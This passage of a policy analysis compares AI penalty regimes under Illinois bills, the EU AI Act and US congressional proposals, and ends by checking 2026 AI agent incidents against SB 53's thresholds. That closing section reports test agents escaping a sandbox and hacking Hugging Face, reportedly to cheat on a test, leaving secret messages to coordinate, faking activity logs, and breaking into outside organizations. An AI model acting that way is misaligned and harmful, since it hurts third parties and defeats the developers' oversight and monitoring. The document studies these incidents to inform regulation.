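The bill also departs from ordinary negligence law. American courts generally treat obeying a safety rule as evidence that a company was careful, but a jury can still find that it should have done more. SB 3444 would make a document written by the developer itself decisive, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill has no fund for victims, whereas the federal law that limits the liability of nuclear power plants requires their operators to carry insurance and contribute to a compensation pool.

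Some objections to AI liability rest on free speech. At the hearing that Cutinello covered, a witness discussing another proposal argued that liability for ideas produced by AI "would undoubtedly violate the First Amendment". If courts agreed, developers might have some protection when a model supplies dangerous information, even without SB 3444. The argument seems much weaker when a model carries out a cyberattack by itself.

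The day after Cunningham filed his bill, Senator Rachel Ventura introduced one that moved in the opposite direction, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026). It sets out rules for suing AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings, much as people can sue the maker of a dangerous machine.

SB 3444 never reached a vote. The Illinois General Assembly's record shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on May 22, the day after passing SB 315. Five days later, Cunningham became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315. BillTrack50 (2026) still listed SB 3444 as in committee in July, and the bill will lapse if legislators don't pass it before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

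## The European Union's AI Act: fines as a share of worldwide turnover

The European Union's AI Act caps fines at a share of a developer's worldwide turnover. A developer with €50 billion in annual sales could owe €1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $3 million under the Illinois law. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to impose fines under the Act since August 2, 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that it had imposed one.

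### What Article 101 punishes

Article 101 fines apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. According to guidance from the European Commission, any company that places such a model on the EU market is a provider, wherever the company is established, so American and Chinese developers can be fined. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher.

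In the text published by the European Commission, a provider can be fined if it intentionally or negligently did one of four things:

- infringed the Act's rules for these models;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk or withdrawing a model;
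- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Some of the rules behind the first item require paperwork, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers, to test the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

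The duty to mitigate risks is the biggest difference from the state laws. New York couldn't fine the developer that openly released a virus-enhancing model with weak safeguards, but the European Commission could argue that the company negligently failed to mitigate a systemic risk and fine it up to 3 percent of its turnover.

Article 101 has no casualty or damage threshold and no separate amount for a first violation, so a company could be fined the full 3 percent for its first infringement even if nobody was hurt. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice. Sixty deaths would presumably make an infringement graver, but the cap is the same regardless of the death toll.

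The Commission imposes the fine itself, whereas in the US states the attorney general has to persuade a court to impose the main penalty. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can usually see the unredacted case file, but its own staff can't.

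A provider can then ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the fine. The court can cancel or reduce it, but it can also increase it, which makes an appeal riskier.

The Commission generally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation, including a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case interrupts the process. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law.

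### Where the €15 million matters

The maximum fine is €15 million for providers with worldwide turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 percent of turnover for providers with more. The Commission can always impose a fine below €15 million.

The Act's highest fines are in Article 99, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Companies that use AI for prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation or social scoring, face up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, however, Article 99 applies the lower of the two amounts, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* notes. Article 101 has no such rule, with an odd result for small model developers:

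| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Cap under Article 101 | Cap for a prohibited practice under Article 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million (small start-up) | €600,000 | €15 million | €1.4 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | €35 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | €3.5 billion |

The start-up could in theory owe ten times as much for a faulty document about its model as for a prohibited practice, but the Commission would have trouble defending a fine of 75 percent of turnover as proportionate.

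The €15 million sum matters most for developers that the state laws leave out. A company with $400 million in revenue is too small for the main state fines but could still owe up to €15 million in Europe.

### Severity without a death count

Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk mostly without numbers. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale".

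To decide which models are covered, the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. The Commission can also designate other models based on criteria such as their capabilities, number of users and access to tools. A dangerous model that was cheap to train could therefore come under the strictest rules, whereas SB 1047's cost test would have excluded it.

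A "serious incident" requires much less harm than a catastrophe does under the state laws. One death is enough, and so is serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. The definition also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. In the water-utility example, the first death would make the attack a serious incident. The death wouldn't trigger a fine by itself, but failing to report the incident could.

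The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. The code sets no maximum number of expected deaths, so two companies could accept different levels of risk. However, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can challenge their reasoning.

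For incidents that have already happened, the code sets deadlines for the first report, which depend on the type of harm:

| Incident involving the model | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

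The deadline for reporting 60 deaths is the same as for reporting one. A stolen model must be reported even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 doesn't require. A company that hasn't signed the code can comply in another way, but it must convince the AI Office that its method is good enough.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Since August 2, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that full enforcement starts in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

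The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but that must be wrong, because Borak (2026) had already reported them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

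Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or held informal talks with the AI Office about compliance.

The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. On October 9, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to a dpa report in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

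Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

#### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

A fine over these incidents would face the objection that the Act does not apply to them. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Four members of the European Parliament also argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to the AFP report *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The four, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, see this as a gap that leaves Europeans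 unprotected.

The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as he said happened with Hugging Face. This reading makes practical sense, since an attack harms the hacked company just as much if it began as a test. But a court would have to reconcile it with the exemption, and none has yet.

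The timing of the attack on Hugging Face could be another obstacle. It took place in July, before Article 101 began to apply on August 2, and EU law generally doesn't allow a penalty that didn't exist at the time of the offense. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's safeguards were still inadequate after that date.

The requests may have given the Commission a simpler basis for a fine. If a company gave a misleading answer in September, the Commission could fine it for that answer, probably without having to decide whether the Act covered the July test.

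The Commission had announced no violation or penalty by mid-October, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*. The steps required made a quick fine unlikely. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicted that corrective orders would outnumber major fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a one-time penalty.

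Staffing may also limit what the Commission can do. AFP reported that the AI Office had about 125 employees, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. Benifei called for more technical staff and for political backing so the office could act quickly.

#### A separate power over AI products

In July 2026, the EU also gave the Commission direct control over AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The first group seems to include chatbots such as ChatGPT. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a power to impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent, presumably of average daily turnover. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, that would be nearly €7 million a day, compared with New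 York's $1,000 a day for failing to register.

The Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases on October 12 and planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

### What data-protection fines suggest about the 3 percent cap

The main argument for using turnover is that the cap scales with the company's size, unlike a fixed sum. Companies also report their turnover every year, so the Commission doesn't have to work out what a training run cost, which a court would have had to do under SB 1047.

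Turnover doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are or how easily it could pay a fine. Meta's 2025 revenue was more than $200 billion, according to *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Its cap could therefore exceed $6 billion, even though most of that revenue comes from advertising. A specialized laboratory with equally dangerous models and €1 billion in sales would face a cap of €30 million, which might still be hard to pay if it was losing money.

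The cap also lags behind a fast-growing company's turnover, because it is based on the previous year's figure. If a developer's turnover triples in a year, 3 percent of the old figure is only 1 percent of the new one. A developer that has raised billions from investors but hasn't sold anything yet faces a cap of €15 million. Article 101 doesn't specify whether a parent company's turnover counts, which could make a large difference to the cap for a laboratory inside a large group.

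The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has had turnover-based fines for longer than the AI Act. Its highest cap is 4 percent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Regulators can set fines far below that cap, as three well-known cases show. The revenue figures are for the parent company in the year before the decision, and the percentages use approximate exchange rates.

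| Company and regulator | Fine | Revenue | 4 percent of revenue | Fine as a share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, France, 2019 | €50 million | $137 billion | $5.5 billion | About 1 percent |
| WhatsApp, Ireland, 2021 | €225 million | $86 billion | $3.4 billion | About 8 percent |
| Meta, Ireland, 2023 | €1.2 billion | $117 billion | $4.7 billion | About 28 percent |

Meta's fine was a record at the time, and most GDPR fines are far smaller, so these cases probably overstate what a typical violation costs. If the Commission applied the same shares of the cap to an AI developer with €50 billion in turnover, the fine would be roughly €15 million to €420 million. A company will probably never pay the full 3 percent of its revenue that some news stories report.

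The high cap still matters, because even Google's fine was about 50 times the $1 million that a US state can seek for a first violation. Turnover can also raise a fine that is far below the cap. In the WhatsApp case, the Irish regulator first proposed €30 million to €50 million. The European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes among the national regulators, told the regulator to reassess the amount and take account of the whole group's turnover, among other factors.

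The GDPR is an imperfect guide because national regulators enforce it. The Commission itself enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6 percent of turnover. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million under that law for failing to assess the risks of illegal products properly, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. That fine is a closer precedent for AI developers because it was for a poor risk assessment. AFP reported, however, that the Commission's investigations of technology companies had already angered Washington, and most of the developers it might fine under the AI Act are American.

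## Proposals in the US Congress: thresholds for halting a model, fines and preemption

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but it is considering several proposals. Most of them would let the federal government stop a company from releasing or using a dangerous model, which none of the three state laws does. Most would also preempt, or override, rules that states now enforce with fines.

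Anthropic wrote one of the proposals, the draft AEGIS Act, and shared it privately with a few congressional offices. Politico reported on it on October 16, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a developer must plan for and report on.

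### From evaluator to judge

Politico's account, as CNA relays it, describes a chain with four links:

1. The developer hires an independent evaluator that has registered with the Commerce Department. It can pay the evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. The evaluator periodically examines the company and its models. If it finds an "imminent enumerated risk", it must tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
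3. The department decides whether the model poses such a risk. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.
4. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The department couldn't act without the judge, even in an emergency.

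The 72-hour deadline, as reported, would start only when the assessment ended, so an evaluator who discovered a serious danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could wait more than five weeks to tell the department. A responsible evaluator would presumably report it sooner, but being paid by the company could discourage that.

The size of any fines in the draft is unconfirmed. Neither CNA nor the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), mentions any. The draft may follow the policy framework behind it, in which Anthropic (2026) recommended civil penalties for failing to conduct required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. These penalties would "escalate with repeated violations and scale with global annual revenue". Such fines would rise for repeat violations, as New York's cap does, and depend on turnover, as the European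 Union's do. For a large developer, they could far exceed $3 million.

### The argument over the threshold

Nathan Calvin, now at Encode AI, wrote that the draft was "not remotely close to meeting the moment". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his critique at length in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on the blog thezvi. Besides the casualty figure, Calvin objected that the head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that a court wouldn't defer to this explanation. Under the draft, the judge would then have to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer and others, but no considerations in favor of suspension are mentioned.

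Calvin thought courts might find it harder to stop a dangerous model under the draft than under existing law. Ordinary injunctions usually require a threat of irreparable injury, but they don't require 50 probable deaths.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that if a model seemed likely to kill only a few people, the government "would not be able to regulate it". This is overstated, because the draft's testing, disclosure and reporting duties don't depend on a finding that catastrophe is imminent. But the article was right that the draft's power to halt a model would be unavailable in that case, and that the three listed causes leave out harms such as AI-powered fraud.

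Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics on X that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law. He said the threshold did not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools, but conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

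His point about liability is sound but limited. The families of 30 people killed with a model's help could still sue its developer, but only after the deaths, which a power to halt a model is meant to prevent.

The point about California is only partly right, because the draft, as reported, uses the same two figures as SB 53 but has a narrower list of causes and requires the risk to be imminent. SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks, whether or not they are imminent. It also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that commit crimes such as murder or theft without human supervision.

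The draft also seems stricter than one of the options in Anthropic's framework. The framework, published in June, suggested that an agency could seek remedies when an evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with safeguards in place. It also suggested that the agency could stop a developer from releasing further models if the developer hadn't completed or published its required evaluations, which wouldn't require the agency to estimate any deaths.

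### Whether a planning figure works for a halt

Uncertainty about the number of deaths does little damage in a planning rule. A developer that can't tell whether an attack would kill 20 people or 200 can include the scenario in its framework anyway, and a needless entry takes some staff time. When the same threshold limits the government's power to halt a model, uncertainty helps the developer, because the government has to show that the risk exceeds the threshold and the developer can argue that the likely toll is below it, at 40 for example.

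Suppose tests show that a model can take over the controls of water-treatment plants, and the evaluator estimates that an attack would kill between 10 and 500 people, depending on the town. Under SB 53, the developer should assess and describe this risk. The AEGIS draft would require a judge to decide, perhaps within hours, what an estimate that spans the threshold proves.

The figure also sets a minimum size for a disaster but no minimum probability. A 90 percent chance of 40 deaths, or 36 expected deaths, would not clearly justify a suspension because 40 deaths is below the threshold. A 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths, or 100 expected deaths, involves a large enough outcome, but a court might still refuse a suspension because it does not consider a 1 percent chance imminent.

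A requirement that harm be imminent could also keep the government from acting in time on models that anyone can download. When a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help make a virus deadlier, an attack might still be two years away. But the government's last good chance to prevent that attack is before publication, since nobody can recall the copies afterward.

Cimino compared the proposed court procedure to urgent action over workplace safety and chemical hazards, but federal workplace-safety law sets a lower threshold than his. It allows the labor secretary to ask a court to stop a practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before the usual enforcement process could remove the danger. One probable death is enough, and a judge can issue a short temporary order without first notifying the employer.

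There is still a case for a high figure when the order is a long, total shutdown. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $1 billion in sales in a little over a week. Its customers would be harmed too, and they might include hospitals or utilities that depend on the model. A government that could impose such losses to prevent a few injuries would have a great deal of power over the industry. The case is much weaker for a 48-hour delay to a release, or for an order that disables one capability. A law could set a low threshold for a short pause and require stronger evidence to extend it.

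Anthropic also has recent reasons to fear abuse. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in June the Commerce Department required a license for exports and even domestic transfers of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers, and the models stayed offline for nearly three weeks. The export controls the department used require no finding about 50 deaths. Cimino said the draft would leave them and other national security powers in place, so the threshold might not prevent a repeat.

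Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and said that someone who distrusted the executive branch might sensibly want to limit its emergency powers. Mowshowitz accepted that officials could abuse these powers, especially by making threats, but still wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court, because some AI disasters might be irreversible.

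Judicial review seems to protect against abuse better than a high casualty threshold does. An official who wanted to punish a company could claim that 60 lives were at risk as easily as six, but in either case a judge could ask for the evidence.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill uses the same figures as SB 53 but lets the Commerce Department halt a model before a judge reviews the case.

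Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary of commerce can suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process can move quickly:

- **Provisional order.** The secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem and respond beforehand, unless the secretary decides that there isn't time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
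- **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request one, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The department has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
- **Final order.** This requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on current facts.
- **Court review.** A developer generally can't challenge the order in court until it becomes final. A judge can then overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

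A company could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days without a judge ruling on the evidence, though it could immediately challenge the law's constitutionality in court. That is a large power, and a company that had just been through the June episode might understandably prefer its own draft.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the threshold. Read literally, this requires only the risk, not the harm, to be present. The secretary could halt the release of the virus-enhancing model even if an attack was probably two years away. A court might read more urgency into "imminent", but timing is a much smaller problem under this definition than in the AEGIS draft.

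The figure is still a problem, because a material risk of 40 deaths from a single incident would not justify an emergency order. The bill has a more flexible standard elsewhere. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. But the evaluator would apply this test only to risks already above the threshold.

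#### Fines that grow every day

The FRONTIER Act has no separate caps for first and repeat violations. It counts each day of a violation as a new one.

| Violation | Civil penalty | Total for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules on frameworks, audits, transparency reports or incidents | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $30 million |
| Breaking most of the rules on licensed evaluators | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $30 million |
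| Operating without registration, registering false information or not paying the fee | $10,000 a day | $300,000 |
| Defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day | Up to $300 million |

None of these fines requires an injury. The registration penalty is ten times the daily fine in New York and Illinois.

The $1 million daily fine also applies to more companies than the state fines. Any frontier developer that breaks a duty in section 4, including the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents, could owe it. A developer with $400 million in revenue would not face the main fines in any of the three states but could face the federal one.

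However, the FRONTIER Act's rules on false statements are narrower than the states'. The states punish materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them. The bill punishes a developer's false statements only in three documents: the registration statement, the report that the largest developers must file after a licensed evaluator's assessment, and the transparency report, where the developer must have known that the statement was inaccurate. An executive who lied about a model's dangers in an interview would not violate the bill's rules on false statements.

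The $10 million fine is the only one tied to the harm threshold, because the secretary can issue an emergency order only if the risk exceeds that threshold. The fine is for violating the order, not for posing the risk. A company earning $137 million a day could afford it for some time, so the bill's other sanctions probably matter more. The attorney general could get a court order without showing irreparable harm, and anyone who willfully violated an emergency order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

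### The other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) at the law firm DLA Piper described on June 8 in *US Federal*. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matched the state laws, and its penalties could reach $1 million per day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. State attorneys general could also have sought penalties, but according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the federal government could have frozen a state's lawsuit by filing its own. The FRONTIER Act kept a version of that rule.

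In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. Its terms are known only from press reports. Stan (2026) wrote in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* on September 14 that the senators had published no text. Two Senate aides said the bill would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain unsafe models, though a company could challenge the block in federal court. The reports give no casualty figure or fine.

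The duty of care would make this bill stronger than the state laws in one respect, because a developer could break the law even if it told the truth about a dangerous model and followed a weak framework. The same would have been true under SB 1047. The importance of this difference would depend on the penalty.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in testing by the Department of Energy before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists the "adverse AI incidents" the tests would look for, including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

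This bill would block a release if the company hadn't cooperated, without requiring officials to predict deaths or damage. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described the program as one of "testing and approval" and quoted Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calling it a "federally mandated veto point". The text published by the U.S. Senate states the more modest purpose of giving Congress data for future oversight. Biometric Update likewise reported that release would depend on compliance. A developer that had submitted everything and received alarming results might therefore still be free to release the model.

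Reason reported a fine of $1 million a day for developers that release a model without complying. Its report doesn't make clear whether this is a fixed amount, a minimum or a maximum. If it is a minimum, a judge couldn't impose a smaller fine for a minor lapse, as judges can under all of the state laws.

| Proposal and type of evidence | Condition for stopping a model | Main fine | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
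| AEGIS draft (press reports and commentary) | Imminent risk above 50 casualties or $1 billion, from three causes, if a judge agrees | Unconfirmed | Overrides rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act (bill text) | Present or impending risk above the same figures, if the commerce secretary finds one | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
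| Great American AI Act (legal summaries) | Unconfirmed | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| Senate talks (press reports) | A model judged unsafe, with no figure reported | None reported | Would override state AI laws |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (press reports for the fine) | Failure to comply with federal testing | $1 million a day | No override reported |

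### What preemption would do to the state fines

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws this clause targets.

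A state can't fine a company for breaking a rule that it can't enforce, so most of the state penalties would disappear:

- Fines for missing documents, unreported incidents and skipped audits fall squarely within the three areas.
- Fines for false statements would probably go too, but the bill spares laws that don't single out AI developers. A state could still use its ordinary law against deceptive business practices.
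- Fines for breaking a framework are less certain. The bill mentions disclosing safety policies and having outsiders check them, so a state could argue that a duty to follow a policy is something else. The sponsors' summary suggests that they would disagree.

Negligence lawsuits would survive as part of generally applicable law. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, since the three areas don't include retaliation against employees.

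The FRONTIER Act would replace the state fines with a federal fine that is larger for long violations but smaller for very short ones. If a developer went 30 days without publishing a framework in 2028, when all three states will require one, its maximum fine for a first violation would be $30 million under the Act, compared with $3 million across the states. If the violation lasted one day, the maximum would be $1 million under the Act and still $3 million across the states. State attorneys general could no longer enforce their own states' laws on this, but those who opted in could also sue for the federal fine.

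The timing is more troubling, because states might lose the ability to enforce their rules months before the federal replacement takes effect. The bill gives no later start date for preemption, but developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, and the government would have up to 180 days to set up the incident-reporting system. The bill also has no clause protecting pending state lawsuits, so a developer could ask a court to dismiss a case about an earlier violation.

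The preemption clause in the Great American AI Act was broader but temporary. It covered state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that it would expire after three years. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its preemption made it harmful overall as written.

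The AEGIS draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Calvin found another provision that seemed to stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model. On that reading, New York could not pass the part of RAISE Act 2.0 that lets a court halt dangerous activities. It probably still could under the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause doesn't mention suspensions.

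This provision could affect cases already in court. Mowshowitz noted that eight states suing OpenAI had asked the court to bar further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards existed. If the states won and the draft then became law, OpenAI could argue that the states could no longer enforce the order.

Anthropic wrote in June that Congress shouldn't preempt state law unless federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed this standard because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws, including on reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted preemption to be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and would revise the text to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating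 a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He also pointed out that some members of Congress won't support a bill that leaves the states unconstrained.

### Where the proposals stood after the election

On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, Baker Botts described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. No member of Congress is known to have introduced it. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft, although the FRONTIER Act keeps its rules on frontier models.

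The FRONTIER Act was introduced in July and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in 2025, with no later step confirmed for either. The Senate negotiators had discussed a committee session to amend and vote on their bill, but no text or vote has been confirmed.

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Before the election, Mowshowitz warned that supporters of preemption might try to pass it in the outgoing Congress's final weeks. Until Congress preempts them, the state fines stand, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

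## The AI agent incidents of 2026 measured against the thresholds

In mid-2026, AI agents that were being tested by their developers broke into the computers of several organizations. In the largest known attack, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in hacking the AI platform Hugging Face. A California official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53. He was probably right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, which require an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth kind covers models that deceive their developers, and evidence that emerged after he spoke makes it much harder to tell whether the attack qualified.

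SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet, and switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models, running as agents, got out and attacked Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), they were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on the test.

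METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local's summary of the findings, agents left secret messages for each other, about 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators examined only the 18 days up to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

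The direct damage seems to have been small. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal analysis written that month, described "limited monetary harm and no physical injury". The largest published cost is OpenAI's own review of its agents' activity. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity, and the review was costing over $500,000 a day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). At $500,000 a day, OpenAI would take about five and a half years to spend $1 billion, and a court might not count a developer's own investigation as property damage.

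Other incidents came to light in the following months:

- At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. Meta also disclosed unauthorized access to outside systems.
- California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also mentions attacks on foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, which may be the same incident.
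- OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are cases that the company reported itself, and many may not have been cyberattacks.

### Was any of this a critical safety incident?

SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident, and only the last can apply without any injury or damage.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Did the 2026 incidents qualify? |
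|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification | Death or bodily injury | No, because there was no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No, because the known harm was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No, because there was no known injury |
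| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

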